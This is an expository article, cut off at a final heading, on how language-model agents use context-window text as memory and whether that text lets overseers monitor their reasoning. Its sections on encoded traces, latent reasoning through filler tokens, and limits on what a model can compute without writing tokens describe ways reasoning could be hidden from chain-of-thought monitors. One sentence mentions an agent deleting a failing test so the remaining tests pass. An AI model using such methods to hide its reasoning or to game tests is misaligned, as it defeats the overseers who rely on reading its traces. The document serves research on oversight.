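# Text in the context window as memory for language-model agents: what it reveals to overseers and how much it can hold

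## How a language model remembers through text

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions by writing commands, and ordinary software runs them and returns the results to the model as text. Programmers use such agents to fix bugs, search documents and run experiments, and one job can take hundreds of steps. The agent has to keep track of what it has tried and found out. The simplest way to do this is to leave the information as text in the model's input, where the model can use it at the next step.

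People can also read the text that an agent uses as memory. Someone who wants to know why an agent deleted a file can look at the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and a second model can search thousands of such records for signs of cheating. It is harder to know how far to trust the record, because the model may compute things it never writes down. The record is also limited in size and lasts only a limited time, so developers who want agents to remember more have reasons to replace it with denser stores that nobody can read.

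### Tokens, forward passes and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, an English token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a paragraph is roughly 100 tokens and 1,500 words are about 2,000 tokens.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input is all the text so far, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass on the result. In a standard model, a 300-token reply takes 300 forward passes.

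The network is usually a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. It is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token in the text. Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position $t$, a layer computes three vectors: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then compares the query with the key of every token up to and including $t$ and takes a weighted average of the values:

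$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ add up to 1. If "the discount is 10%" appears a thousand tokens back, a large weight on those tokens brings the 10% into the computation of the next word.

The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when the text grows. The server therefore stores them in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for new tokens. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for every token it adds.

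The context window is the text, both input and output, that a model can use when it writes the next token. Its size is measured in tokens. Most of the current models listed in Anthropic's *Context windows* have a limit of one million tokens, or around 750,000 English words.

### What carries over from one call to the next

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after training, so each new call to the model has only those same weights and its own input to work with.

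Developers can see this in the interfaces they use to reach these models. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the greeting "Hello, Claude" takes 12 input tokens. To ask a follow-up question, the developer sends the greeting, the model's reply and the new question together, which takes 30 input tokens. The developer can even write the earlier "reply" by hand, and the model continues as if it had produced those words, because it has no other record to compare them with. Reasoning blocks are an exception, because they carry a cryptographic signature and the software around the model rejects altered ones. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the conversation on its own servers for a few minutes, so that the developer sends only the new messages, but the model still depends on the stored text.

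### An agent fixes a failing test

An agent runs this same arrangement in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles an input from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the input, and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

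Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to fix the code for a small online shop. One test puts an item priced at 100 in the cart, applies a 10% discount and expects a total of 90. The test fails. The table shows how the agent's context changes during the job. The token counts are invented but realistic.

| Point in the job | What the context gains | Tokens added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Instructions and tool descriptions (3,000); the programmer's request (30) | 3,030 | 3,030 |
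| Call 1 | Trace: run the test first (60). Command (30). Tool output: expected 90, got 81, with an error listing (400) | 490 | 3,520 |
| Call 2 | Trace: 81 is 90 less another 10%, so the discount may apply twice (120). Command to print the cart file (20). Tool output: the file (900) | 1,040 | 4,560 |
| Call 3 | Trace: two functions both subtract the discount (250). Note: "Fix the cart total. Refunds use it too, so run ALL tests at the end" (60). Edit command (120). Tool output: file saved (20) | 450 | 5,010 |
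| Call 4 | Trace: the fix is in, the full run is still to do (40). Command (20). Tool output: 14 tests pass (150) | 210 | 5,220 |
| Call 5 | Message to the programmer (60) | 60 | 5,280 |

A trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. A note is scratchpad text the agent writes to use later. Codex has a built-in planning tool for this purpose.

Because of the note, the agent runs all the tests in call 4, not just the one that failed. If the harness had dropped the note and the trace of call 3, the model might have worked out the point about refunds again from the printed file. If the harness had also dropped the file, nothing in the input would have suggested that refunds mattered, and the agent could easily have stopped after one passing test.

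Each call sends the whole history again, so the model receives 21,340 tokens of input over the five calls, although the context never exceeds 5,280. Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work. The server keeps its computation for the unchanged part of the input and processes only the new part. This works only if the new input begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin explains that this is why Codex, when possible, reports a changed setting in a new message at the end instead of editing earlier messages. Until the window fills up, the context is therefore close to a running log, which is also useful to anyone who wants to inspect it afterwards.

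The programmer may not see all of that log. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block, then sends the block back with the next request for OpenAI's server to decrypt. The reasoning is still text in the model's context, but only OpenAI can read it in full.

### Four places to keep information

Context-resident memory is information that an agent keeps as text in its context window, where it can use it without a retrieval step. Everything in the table is context-resident memory, whether the model, the programmer or a tool produced the text. An agent can also use three other memory stores.

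The weights hold what the model learned in training, including our agent's knowledge of Python and of how discounts work. They are the same for every customer, and they contain nothing about this shop's failing test unless someone retrains the model.

External files and databases can be far larger than any context window, and they remain after the session ends. An agent can use their contents only after reading them into its context. The cart file was on the disk before the job began, but it had no influence on the model until call 2 printed it into the context.

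A transformer stores the text it has already processed as numerical activations, mainly in the key-value cache. In a standard model, the text and the weights determine these activations, apart from rounding, so an operator can delete the cache and rebuild it from the text. The cache therefore saves time but carries no information from one call to the next that the model couldn't recompute from the text. However, it does contain the results of the model's intermediate computations, which nobody can see by reading the text.

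Text in the context is the simplest of the four because it needs no new part. The model already writes text, and attention reads it back. This requires no training run and no search step that could fetch the wrong document. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory, which stores intermediate results for further reasoning, and adds that people can, by default, understand what the chain of thought holds. But the window is finite, and longer inputs take more compute to process.

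### History: from scratchpads to reasoning models

The practice began as a way to get better answers. In 2021 large models could write simple programs but had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to models having to answer in one forward pass, which has the same number of layers however hard the problem is. They trained models to write the intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. The carry is context-resident memory because the model writes it down at one step and uses it, through attention, at the next. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one had some success, and the larger ones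 had more.

Results on real programs were more mixed. With little training data, the scratchpad model correctly predicted what short Python functions return on about 5% of problems, while a model that answered directly solved 10%. With far more data, the scratchpad model solved 26.6%. The context window held 1,024 tokens, of which the model could write 512, so Nye and colleagues scored only the 212 of 500 test problems whose steps would fit.

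*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a sufficiently large model needs no special training for this. The researchers put eight worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated the form of the examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given ordinary examples, but when given worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Accuracy on a standard set of such problems more than doubled for the largest models, while small models gained nothing. Wei and colleagues also called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but cautioned that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

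The terms "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" are both still in use. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes them by purpose. It describes a scratchpad as a workspace whose entries later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as a list of intermediate values in order, without any management of them. In practice the difference is small, because both are tokens in the same window. In the shop example, the model could have found the point about refunds in the trace just as well as in the note.

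*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended the use of text as memory to agents. It described an agent's context at step $t$ as the sequence of observations and actions so far, $c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$, and added another kind of action, a thought $\hat a_t$ in ordinary language. A thought brings back no observation and changes only the context, which becomes $c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat a_t)$. In a text-based household game, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink, although its context already showed that the sink did not contain one. Thoughts helped a great deal in that game, where the method beat earlier trained agents by 34 percentage points. They helped little on questions that require several Wikipedia passages, raising accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4%.

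In all this work, people supplied the examples of reasoning. Nye and colleagues had already suggested reinforcement learning as the next step. In this method, the model tries many solutions and training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. OpenAI released a model of this type, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a demanding school mathematics competition with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, depended on the correctness of the final answer and the layout of the response, but not on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning traces grew to hundreds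 and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not include length.

With o1, OpenAI also treated the chain of thought as a way to monitor the model. It wrote that a hidden chain of thought would let it "read the mind" of the model, provided the chain was faithful and legible. For that reason, it chose not to train the chain to comply with its policies or to please users, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw text.

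## Storing, computing and explaining: three roles of written reasoning

OpenAI hoped that a chain of thought would let people "read the mind" of a model. Whether it does depends on what the model uses the text for. In the shop example, the text from call 3 had three uses. While writing it, the agent worked out that two functions both subtracted the discount. The text held the reminder about refunds that the agent needed one call later. A programmer can also read it to find out why the agent edited the file.

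A trace stores when it keeps a result that a later step uses. It computes when writing it gets the model to a result that it would have missed by answering at once. It explains when it tells a reader why the model chose an answer or an action. These roles often go together, but each can occur without the others:

- An agent copies the order number 48213 from a tool's output into its notes and uses it twenty steps later. This is only storage. Copying the number solved nothing, and the number gives no reason for anything.
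- A model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon without writing any reasoning. Some models get such sums right slightly more often if a row of dots stands between the question and the answer. The dots give the model room to compute, but a reader learns nothing from them.
- An agent finishes a job and then writes, truthfully, that it deleted a file because it was a duplicate. The decision came earlier and no later step uses the sentence, so it only explains.

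In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately separated these roles. They trained versions of a model with 7 billion weights on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 worked solutions for each. One version learned to write out a full solution even when the prompt contained the correct answer, so its text looked like an explanation although the answer came from the prompt. Another learned to answer questions about dates after writing the solution to an unrelated puzzle about islands on a grid. The content of that solution could not help with the dates, so any benefit had to come from the extra forward passes used to write it. A third wrote its solutions in a code that replaced numbers and key terms. The model could still use this text to store information and compute, but a reader without the codebook would struggle to follow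 it.

### Tokens as state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers treat the trace as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one step passes to the next, rather than as a story about the model's thinking. It compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets completely every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, leave out most of the mental arithmetic behind them, and perhaps use private abbreviations, so someone else could easily misread the board.

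In symbols, let $S_0$ be the user's input and let $\mathcal M$ be one forward pass together with the choice of the next token. Then

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus\mathcal M(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ appends the new token to the text. Each pass receives $S_k$ and nothing else.

Anyone who has the text and the weights can rebuild the key-value cache. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the text already contains the chosen tokens.

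So, given fixed weights, the text completely specifies the state. It can do this without explaining anything to a person, who reads the text but does not carry out the computation in the weights. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The next number is always the sum of the products of the earlier numbers, paired from opposite ends: 42 = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1. A program that writes one number per step needs the whole list so far to continue. But few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, because the list does not include the rule.

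The list could reveal even less. A program could compute two numbers at each step and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Or it could add 10 to each number when writing and subtract 10 when reading, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well with these altered numbers, but they would mislead anyone who assumed they were the actual results.

These are toy programs, and they show only what is possible. Levy and colleagues concede that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense, because a private code would go against the patterns in the training text. How often models depart from that sense is a question for experiments. But the argument does establish that a model's need for its trace is not enough to conclude that the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

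### The file-lock experiment

If the text is the state, deleting it should make the model lose whatever it stored there, and changing it should change what the model does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested both predictions on an agent in a toy file system with three log files and a report. Each file is locked or unlocked, and the agent issues one command per turn. It has to move every unlocked log to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

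The first message lists all the locks. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. It announces which file it toggled, but not whether that file is now locked. If beta.log starts locked and the job toggles it twice, it is locked again. The agent can always work out whether a file is locked, because every message and command stays in its context for the whole episode, which lasts up to eight turns.

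The agents ran on two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with about 8 and 9 billion weights. Both can reason before a command or give the command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned and, separately, how much of its earlier writing stayed in the context. By default, the chat format of both models drops old reasoning and keeps only the short reply that follows it. They measured the violation rate, which is the share of all attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder that targeted a locked file. They also ran Qwen3-8B in longer episodes, with sixteen turns and seven toggles.

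| Current turn | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning, then command | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning, then command | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, then command | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from reasoning at the current turn. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning that is discarded before the next turn still cuts violations by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping it cuts them by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B the figures are 10.4 and 1.4 points, though the comparison is less certain. Qwen3-8B also completed about three-quarters of its episodes correctly with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents did not become safer by avoiding the task.

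Storing the reasoning still helped. In the sixteen-turn episodes, keeping all of it lowered the violation rate by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1), even though the agent also reasoned afresh at every turn. Earlier reasoning also helped agents that could not reason at the current turn. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and made the agent answer directly, with and without its earlier reasoning in the context. With the reasoning present, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file 5 times instead of 21, and Qwen3.5-9B 5 times instead of 39. Part of this reduction came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files in these decisions, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh with no earlier reasoning in the context.

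### When a note goes out of date

A stored note records what was true when the agent wrote it, so it can become outdated, but fresh reasoning can correct it. To measure this, Mouseli and Moayedi picked moments when the agent's last note about a file, such as "beta.log is unlocked", was correct. They then compared the agent's next command with and without a new announcement that the job had toggled that file.

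Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly reacted to the toggle. It moved the file in 36 of 75 cases when its note was still right, and in 31 of 75 when the toggle had just locked the file. It made that mistake only 10 times with its notes removed, so the notes did harm here. Qwen3.5-9B reacted somewhat more, and moved the newly locked file 17 times with its notes and 20 times without them.

When the agents reasoned first and kept their notes, such mistakes fell to 21 for Qwen3-8B and to 1 for Qwen3.5-9B, which often checked the file before doing anything else. In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's mistakes, the job had toggled the same file before. In eleven of these traces, the agent wrote that the toggle had happened "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, numbering the announcements, as in "Event after command 4", reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

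### Does the agent act on what it wrote?

Fresh reasoning could help just because it gives the model more forward passes before it produces a command. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and inserted different texts before the command. The table shows the violation rate per attempt. Each rate is based on 25 to 128 attempts, so small differences mean little.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
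|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the agent's own reasoning has tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning the agent wrote in a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of all locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
| The agent's own reasoning for this situation | 6% | 4% |

Dots did not help, so extra forward passes alone were not enough for these models. More surprisingly, both models often moved files that the correct table listed as locked, even though the table contained everything they needed to know about the files. The table also made Qwen3-8B check less and move more, so its total number of violations did not fall. The agent's own reasoning must therefore contribute something beyond a record of the locks, probably the inference that a locked file should be left alone.

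An experiment that swapped reasoning traces supports the same conclusion. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reason about each. Neither model moved the locked file when using its own reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although the history in the same context contradicted that reasoning. In a harder variant, where the agent had to take a later toggle into account, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped reasoning, compared with 4 with its own. The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B.

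In all but one pair, replacing only the trace's statements about the lock did not change whether the agent moved the file. One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the conclusion "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. The agents seem to act on the plan in the trace more than on the facts listed in it.

Experiments with two small models from one developer on one toy task can show that storage and computation are separable in a working agent, and that an agent can act on its written reasoning even when the evidence in its context contradicts it. How much each role matters in other models and tasks remains unknown from these results. The full history was always in the context, so a note was never the only copy of a fact, as it can be when software deletes old tool outputs. Larger models may also need less writing for a task this simple. Within the Qwen3 family,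 reasoning reduced violations by 20.5 points at 8 billion weights and by 11.5 at 14 billion. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test whether a monitor could use the traces to predict violations.

### When meaningless tokens help

Dots did nothing for the file-lock agents, and commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from such filler tokens either. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to use filler. They trained a tiny model, with 34 million weights, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of digit strings and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of twelve entries, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, when it answered at once,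 and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

The dots help because this problem splits into many pieces that the model can compute in parallel. At each dot, one layer can add one pair of entries, and the next layer can look for a third entry that cancels the sum. At the final token, the model then checks whether there was a match at any dot. All this happens in the activations, and the dots never change.

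When a model writes down a digit of an intermediate result, the digit enters the first layer as new input, and another full pass through the network can build on it. A filler dot cannot carry a result back this way, because the next input is a dot whatever the network has computed. Filler therefore adds room for parallel work but does not allow a longer sequence of dependent steps. Proofs about serial computation make this difference precise.

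Pfau and colleagues' model also had difficulty learning to use the dots. It needed training examples that spelled out the pairwise sums. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than without dots. Examples in which each step depended on the previous one did not teach it to use the dots either.

Some newer and much larger models do gain from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots, lorem ipsum text and repeated copies of the question worked about equally well. On generated arithmetic problems, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%. Several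 other models gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53% to 32%. Filler helped Opus 4.5 much less than written reasoning, with which it solved 91% of the competition problems.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler dots. On small systems of equations, the filler raised their accuracy from 31% to 61% and from 18% to 36%. Brauer and colleagues translated the activations at each dot into the tokens they most resembled. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

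To check that the model used these values, the researchers copied the dots' part of the key-value cache from one question to another. In a test with simple sums and 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both prompts, and only their cached activations differed. This is latent reasoning, multi-step reasoning carried in numerical activations instead of text. It also supports the point about the cache, since the question, the dots and the weights together fully determine the state, but a reader can learn nothing from the dots.

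Extra computation may not be the whole cause of these gains. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the benefit depends on the choice of filler tokens, and that different tokens work best for different models. It also notes that inserting tokens changes token positions and attention patterns.

The file-lock task may be solvable in principle with dots, even though the two Qwen models failed at it that way. To know whether a file is locked, a model needs only the file's starting state and whether the number of toggles since then is odd or even, and it can count the toggles of several files in parallel. The Qwen models probably never learned to use dots for this, or could not work out the right command from the lock's state without written reasoning.

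### When the wording matters

Even if a model depends on the content of its trace, it may use that content in a way that readers do not expect, like the program that adds 10 to every number. Rewording the trace can test for this. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning should perform as well with a paraphrase as with the original, but rewording should break a code hidden in word choice, punctuation or layout.

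In 2025, researchers tried this on an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 10,000 of its correct mathematical traces, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the underlying base model to write in the paraphrased form. The resulting model solved almost as many problems as the same base model trained on the original traces. A smaller model that learned to count to 3,000 before answering did no better than one that answered directly. Hidden codes in the wording therefore contributed little if anything on these mathematics problems. The paraphrasing test would miss a code that survives paraphrasing, such as one based on which ideas the model mentions.

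Liu and colleagues turned rewording and two related changes into scores that developers can track during training. Each score compares the probability the model gives to its own answer before and after a change to the trace. For the score they call necessity, the change is to remove the trace:

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\log p_{\text{with}}-\log p_{\text{without}}}{-(\log p_{\text{with}}+\log p_{\text{without}})}$$

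If the answer has probability 0.9 with the trace and 0.1 without it, the necessity score is 0.91; if the trace makes no difference, the score is 0. Another score is computed by replacing the trace with an equally long one from an unrelated task, to test whether the content matters or only the length. The last is computed by replacing the trace with a paraphrase. Together, the three scores distinguished the specially trained models described earlier. They need care when the model is almost certain, because a change from 0.999 to 0.99 hardly affects the answer but gives a necessity score of 0.82.

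*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) ran a related check, replacing each trace with one of similar length from another question. This made the original answer less probable on average in every model tested, and the paper concludes that the models were not just using the tokens as room for hidden computation. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a trace about the wrong question can mislead a model as well as deprive it of useful text. In the file-lock task, Qwen3-8B had a violation rate of 82% with reasoning from another episode, compared with 49% with no reasoning. The swap shows that models respond to the content of the trace, but they could still be doing some hidden computation as well.

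The content of a trace matters most when the next step needs a result that the model cannot recompute in a single forward pass, such as the carry in a long sum. It also matters when the text contains a plan, as the swapped traces showed. It matters less when the work splits into parallel pieces, or when the model could have given the same answer straight away. One job can include both kinds of step. In the shop example, a capable model could probably tell from the numbers 81 and 90 alone that the discount applied twice, regardless of what it wrote about them, but it ran all the tests at the end because of the note.

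## Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A model has to write down the carry in a long sum because it cannot work out the whole answer in one forward pass. Many safety researchers hope that the same holds for longer and more dangerous work, such as planning to sabotage a project, because the model would then have to leave part of its planning in the trace. Their argument has four premises:

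1. Some tasks need many steps in sequence, each of which uses the result of the step before.
2. A standard transformer can carry out only a limited number of such steps in one forward pass.
3. It can carry out more only by writing tokens and reading them back.
4. The tokens mean roughly the same to the model as they do to people.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the 2025 position paper, Korbak concludes that transformers have to use a legible chain of thought as working memory when a task is difficult enough. Korbak defines "difficult enough" as impossible for the model to complete without a chain of thought. This definition makes part of the claim true by definition and leaves open which tasks are that difficult.

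### Following five cups

Five cups labeled A to E stand in a row. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and a model has to work out where cup A ends up. The right-hand column shows what the model could write after each swap.

| Places that swap cups | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 5 | E B D A C |
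| 1 and 3 | D B E A C |

If the model writes out these rows, each new row takes the same small amount of work, no matter how many swaps came before it. The model finds the last row and the next swap, then exchanges two letters.

If the model has to answer immediately, it must combine all the swaps inside one forward pass. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, because attention can work on many pairs at the same time. Six swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. Each round uses some layers, so a model with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out as the number of swaps grows.

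Some tasks have a shortcut, such as counting the toggles in the file-lock task. In the cup task, the order of the swaps also matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the opposite order gives C A B. Even so, mathematicians know how to reduce the problem to a fixed number of counting steps for up to four cups, however many swaps there are, but nobody knows such a method for five.

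The premise that some tasks need many steps therefore holds only if no shortcuts exist, which is hard to prove. It is also unclear how many dangerous tasks are like the cups example. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite an older result that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems cannot be solved in only a few rounds of parallel work. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) expect that starting a secret copy of an AI system or plotting to gain power would take a lot of sequential reasoning, but they acknowledge that a model can do some bad things without much of it. For example, an agent needs little planning to delete a failing test so that the remaining tests all pass.

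### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study parallel computation using circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The number of gates in these circuits can grow polynomially with the input length, and each gate can read any number of values, for example to check whether most of them are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate reads at most two values, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairwise method for the cups.

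*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The limit for the cups then follows from David Barrington's 1986 proof that a simple translation turns every problem in NC¹ into a question about reordering five objects. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could follow five cups through any number of swaps without a chain of thought, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

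Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the five-object problem at every length without a trace. This holds even if the builder chooses new weights for each input length and widens the layers as the input grows. A fixed number of layers is enough if the transformer can write a number of tokens proportional to the input length. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and *Applicative theories can count*, a logic paper from November 2026, still describes the question as open.

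The theorem also has a practical weakness, because it does not specify the length at which a given model must fail. Ten rounds of pairwise combination cover a thousand swaps, and large models have dozens of layers, so in principle they might follow quite a long game in one pass.

Trained models do much worse than that. Li and colleagues trained transformers of various depths from scratch on sequences of reorderings of five elements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the intermediate arrangements as a chain of thought, shallow models learned the task well. A third group was trained to predict the same arrangements while reading the input, but could not write them out and still failed, so the more informative training does not explain the improvement. Shallow models in this third group did well at adding numbers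 modulo 7, a task with a parallel shortcut, when the sequences were moderately long.

In the chain-of-thought condition, the researchers supplied the correct chain instead of having the model write one, and counted a success only if the model predicted every token of that chain.

### What written tokens add

In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens. An activation in layer 20 can influence layer 21 at a later token, but never layer 5. The key-value cache doesn't change this, because each layer reads only its own stored keys and values. A path through the activations can therefore go through each layer only once, however long the text is.

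Writing a token returns a result from the last layer to the first. Li and colleagues use this to show that a transformer with $T$ written tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can. Each token records the output of one gate. To compute the next gate's output, attention fetches the two values it needs from the text, and the network combines them. The circuit can therefore have any depth.

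Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much a given number of tokens adds. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ intermediate tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{SPACE}(t+\log n),$$

where $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about $t$ steps. $\mathrm{SPACE}$ limits the machine's memory instead.

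For the left side, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records only the changes made in that step, which are the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. When the machine returns to an earlier position, attention looks up the most recent change there. A coding agent can similarly work out what a file now contains from its log of edits.

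The right side holds because a program that stores only the text can recompute every forward pass with very little extra memory.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so not five cups at every length |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
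| About $n$ | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including five cups (120 possible rows) |
| Polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The negative statements in the table depend on unproved conjectures. A very short trace adds little because a circuit can try every possible trace in parallel. With $\log_2 n$ tokens and two choices for each, there are only $n$ of them. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a trace this short would help. Solving the one-way streets problem with their method takes about $n^2$ tokens, so an input of 1,000 tokens would already fill a window of a million.

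These theorems are about idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. Their positive results also assume that each attention head divides its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, that a token attends only to the tokens before it, and that normalisation is slightly more flexible than usual. Their limits hold without these last three assumptions. Li and colleagues also consider numbers with a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware, and get a stricter limit. On long enough inputs, a model without a trace cannot even compute whether a count is odd or even. This limit does not prevent a model from tracking seven toggles in the file-lock task.

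The limits apply to trained models because no training can teach a network something it cannot represent. The positive results are weaker in practice because suitable weights may exist that training never finds.

A standard transformer can reason for longer only by writing tokens, but other designs have other ways to do it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before writing a token, can do everything a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. Overseers can therefore rely on long reasoning passing through text only as long as developers keep the standard design, and several groups are already building models that reason in activations.

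### Necessary tokens need not be readable

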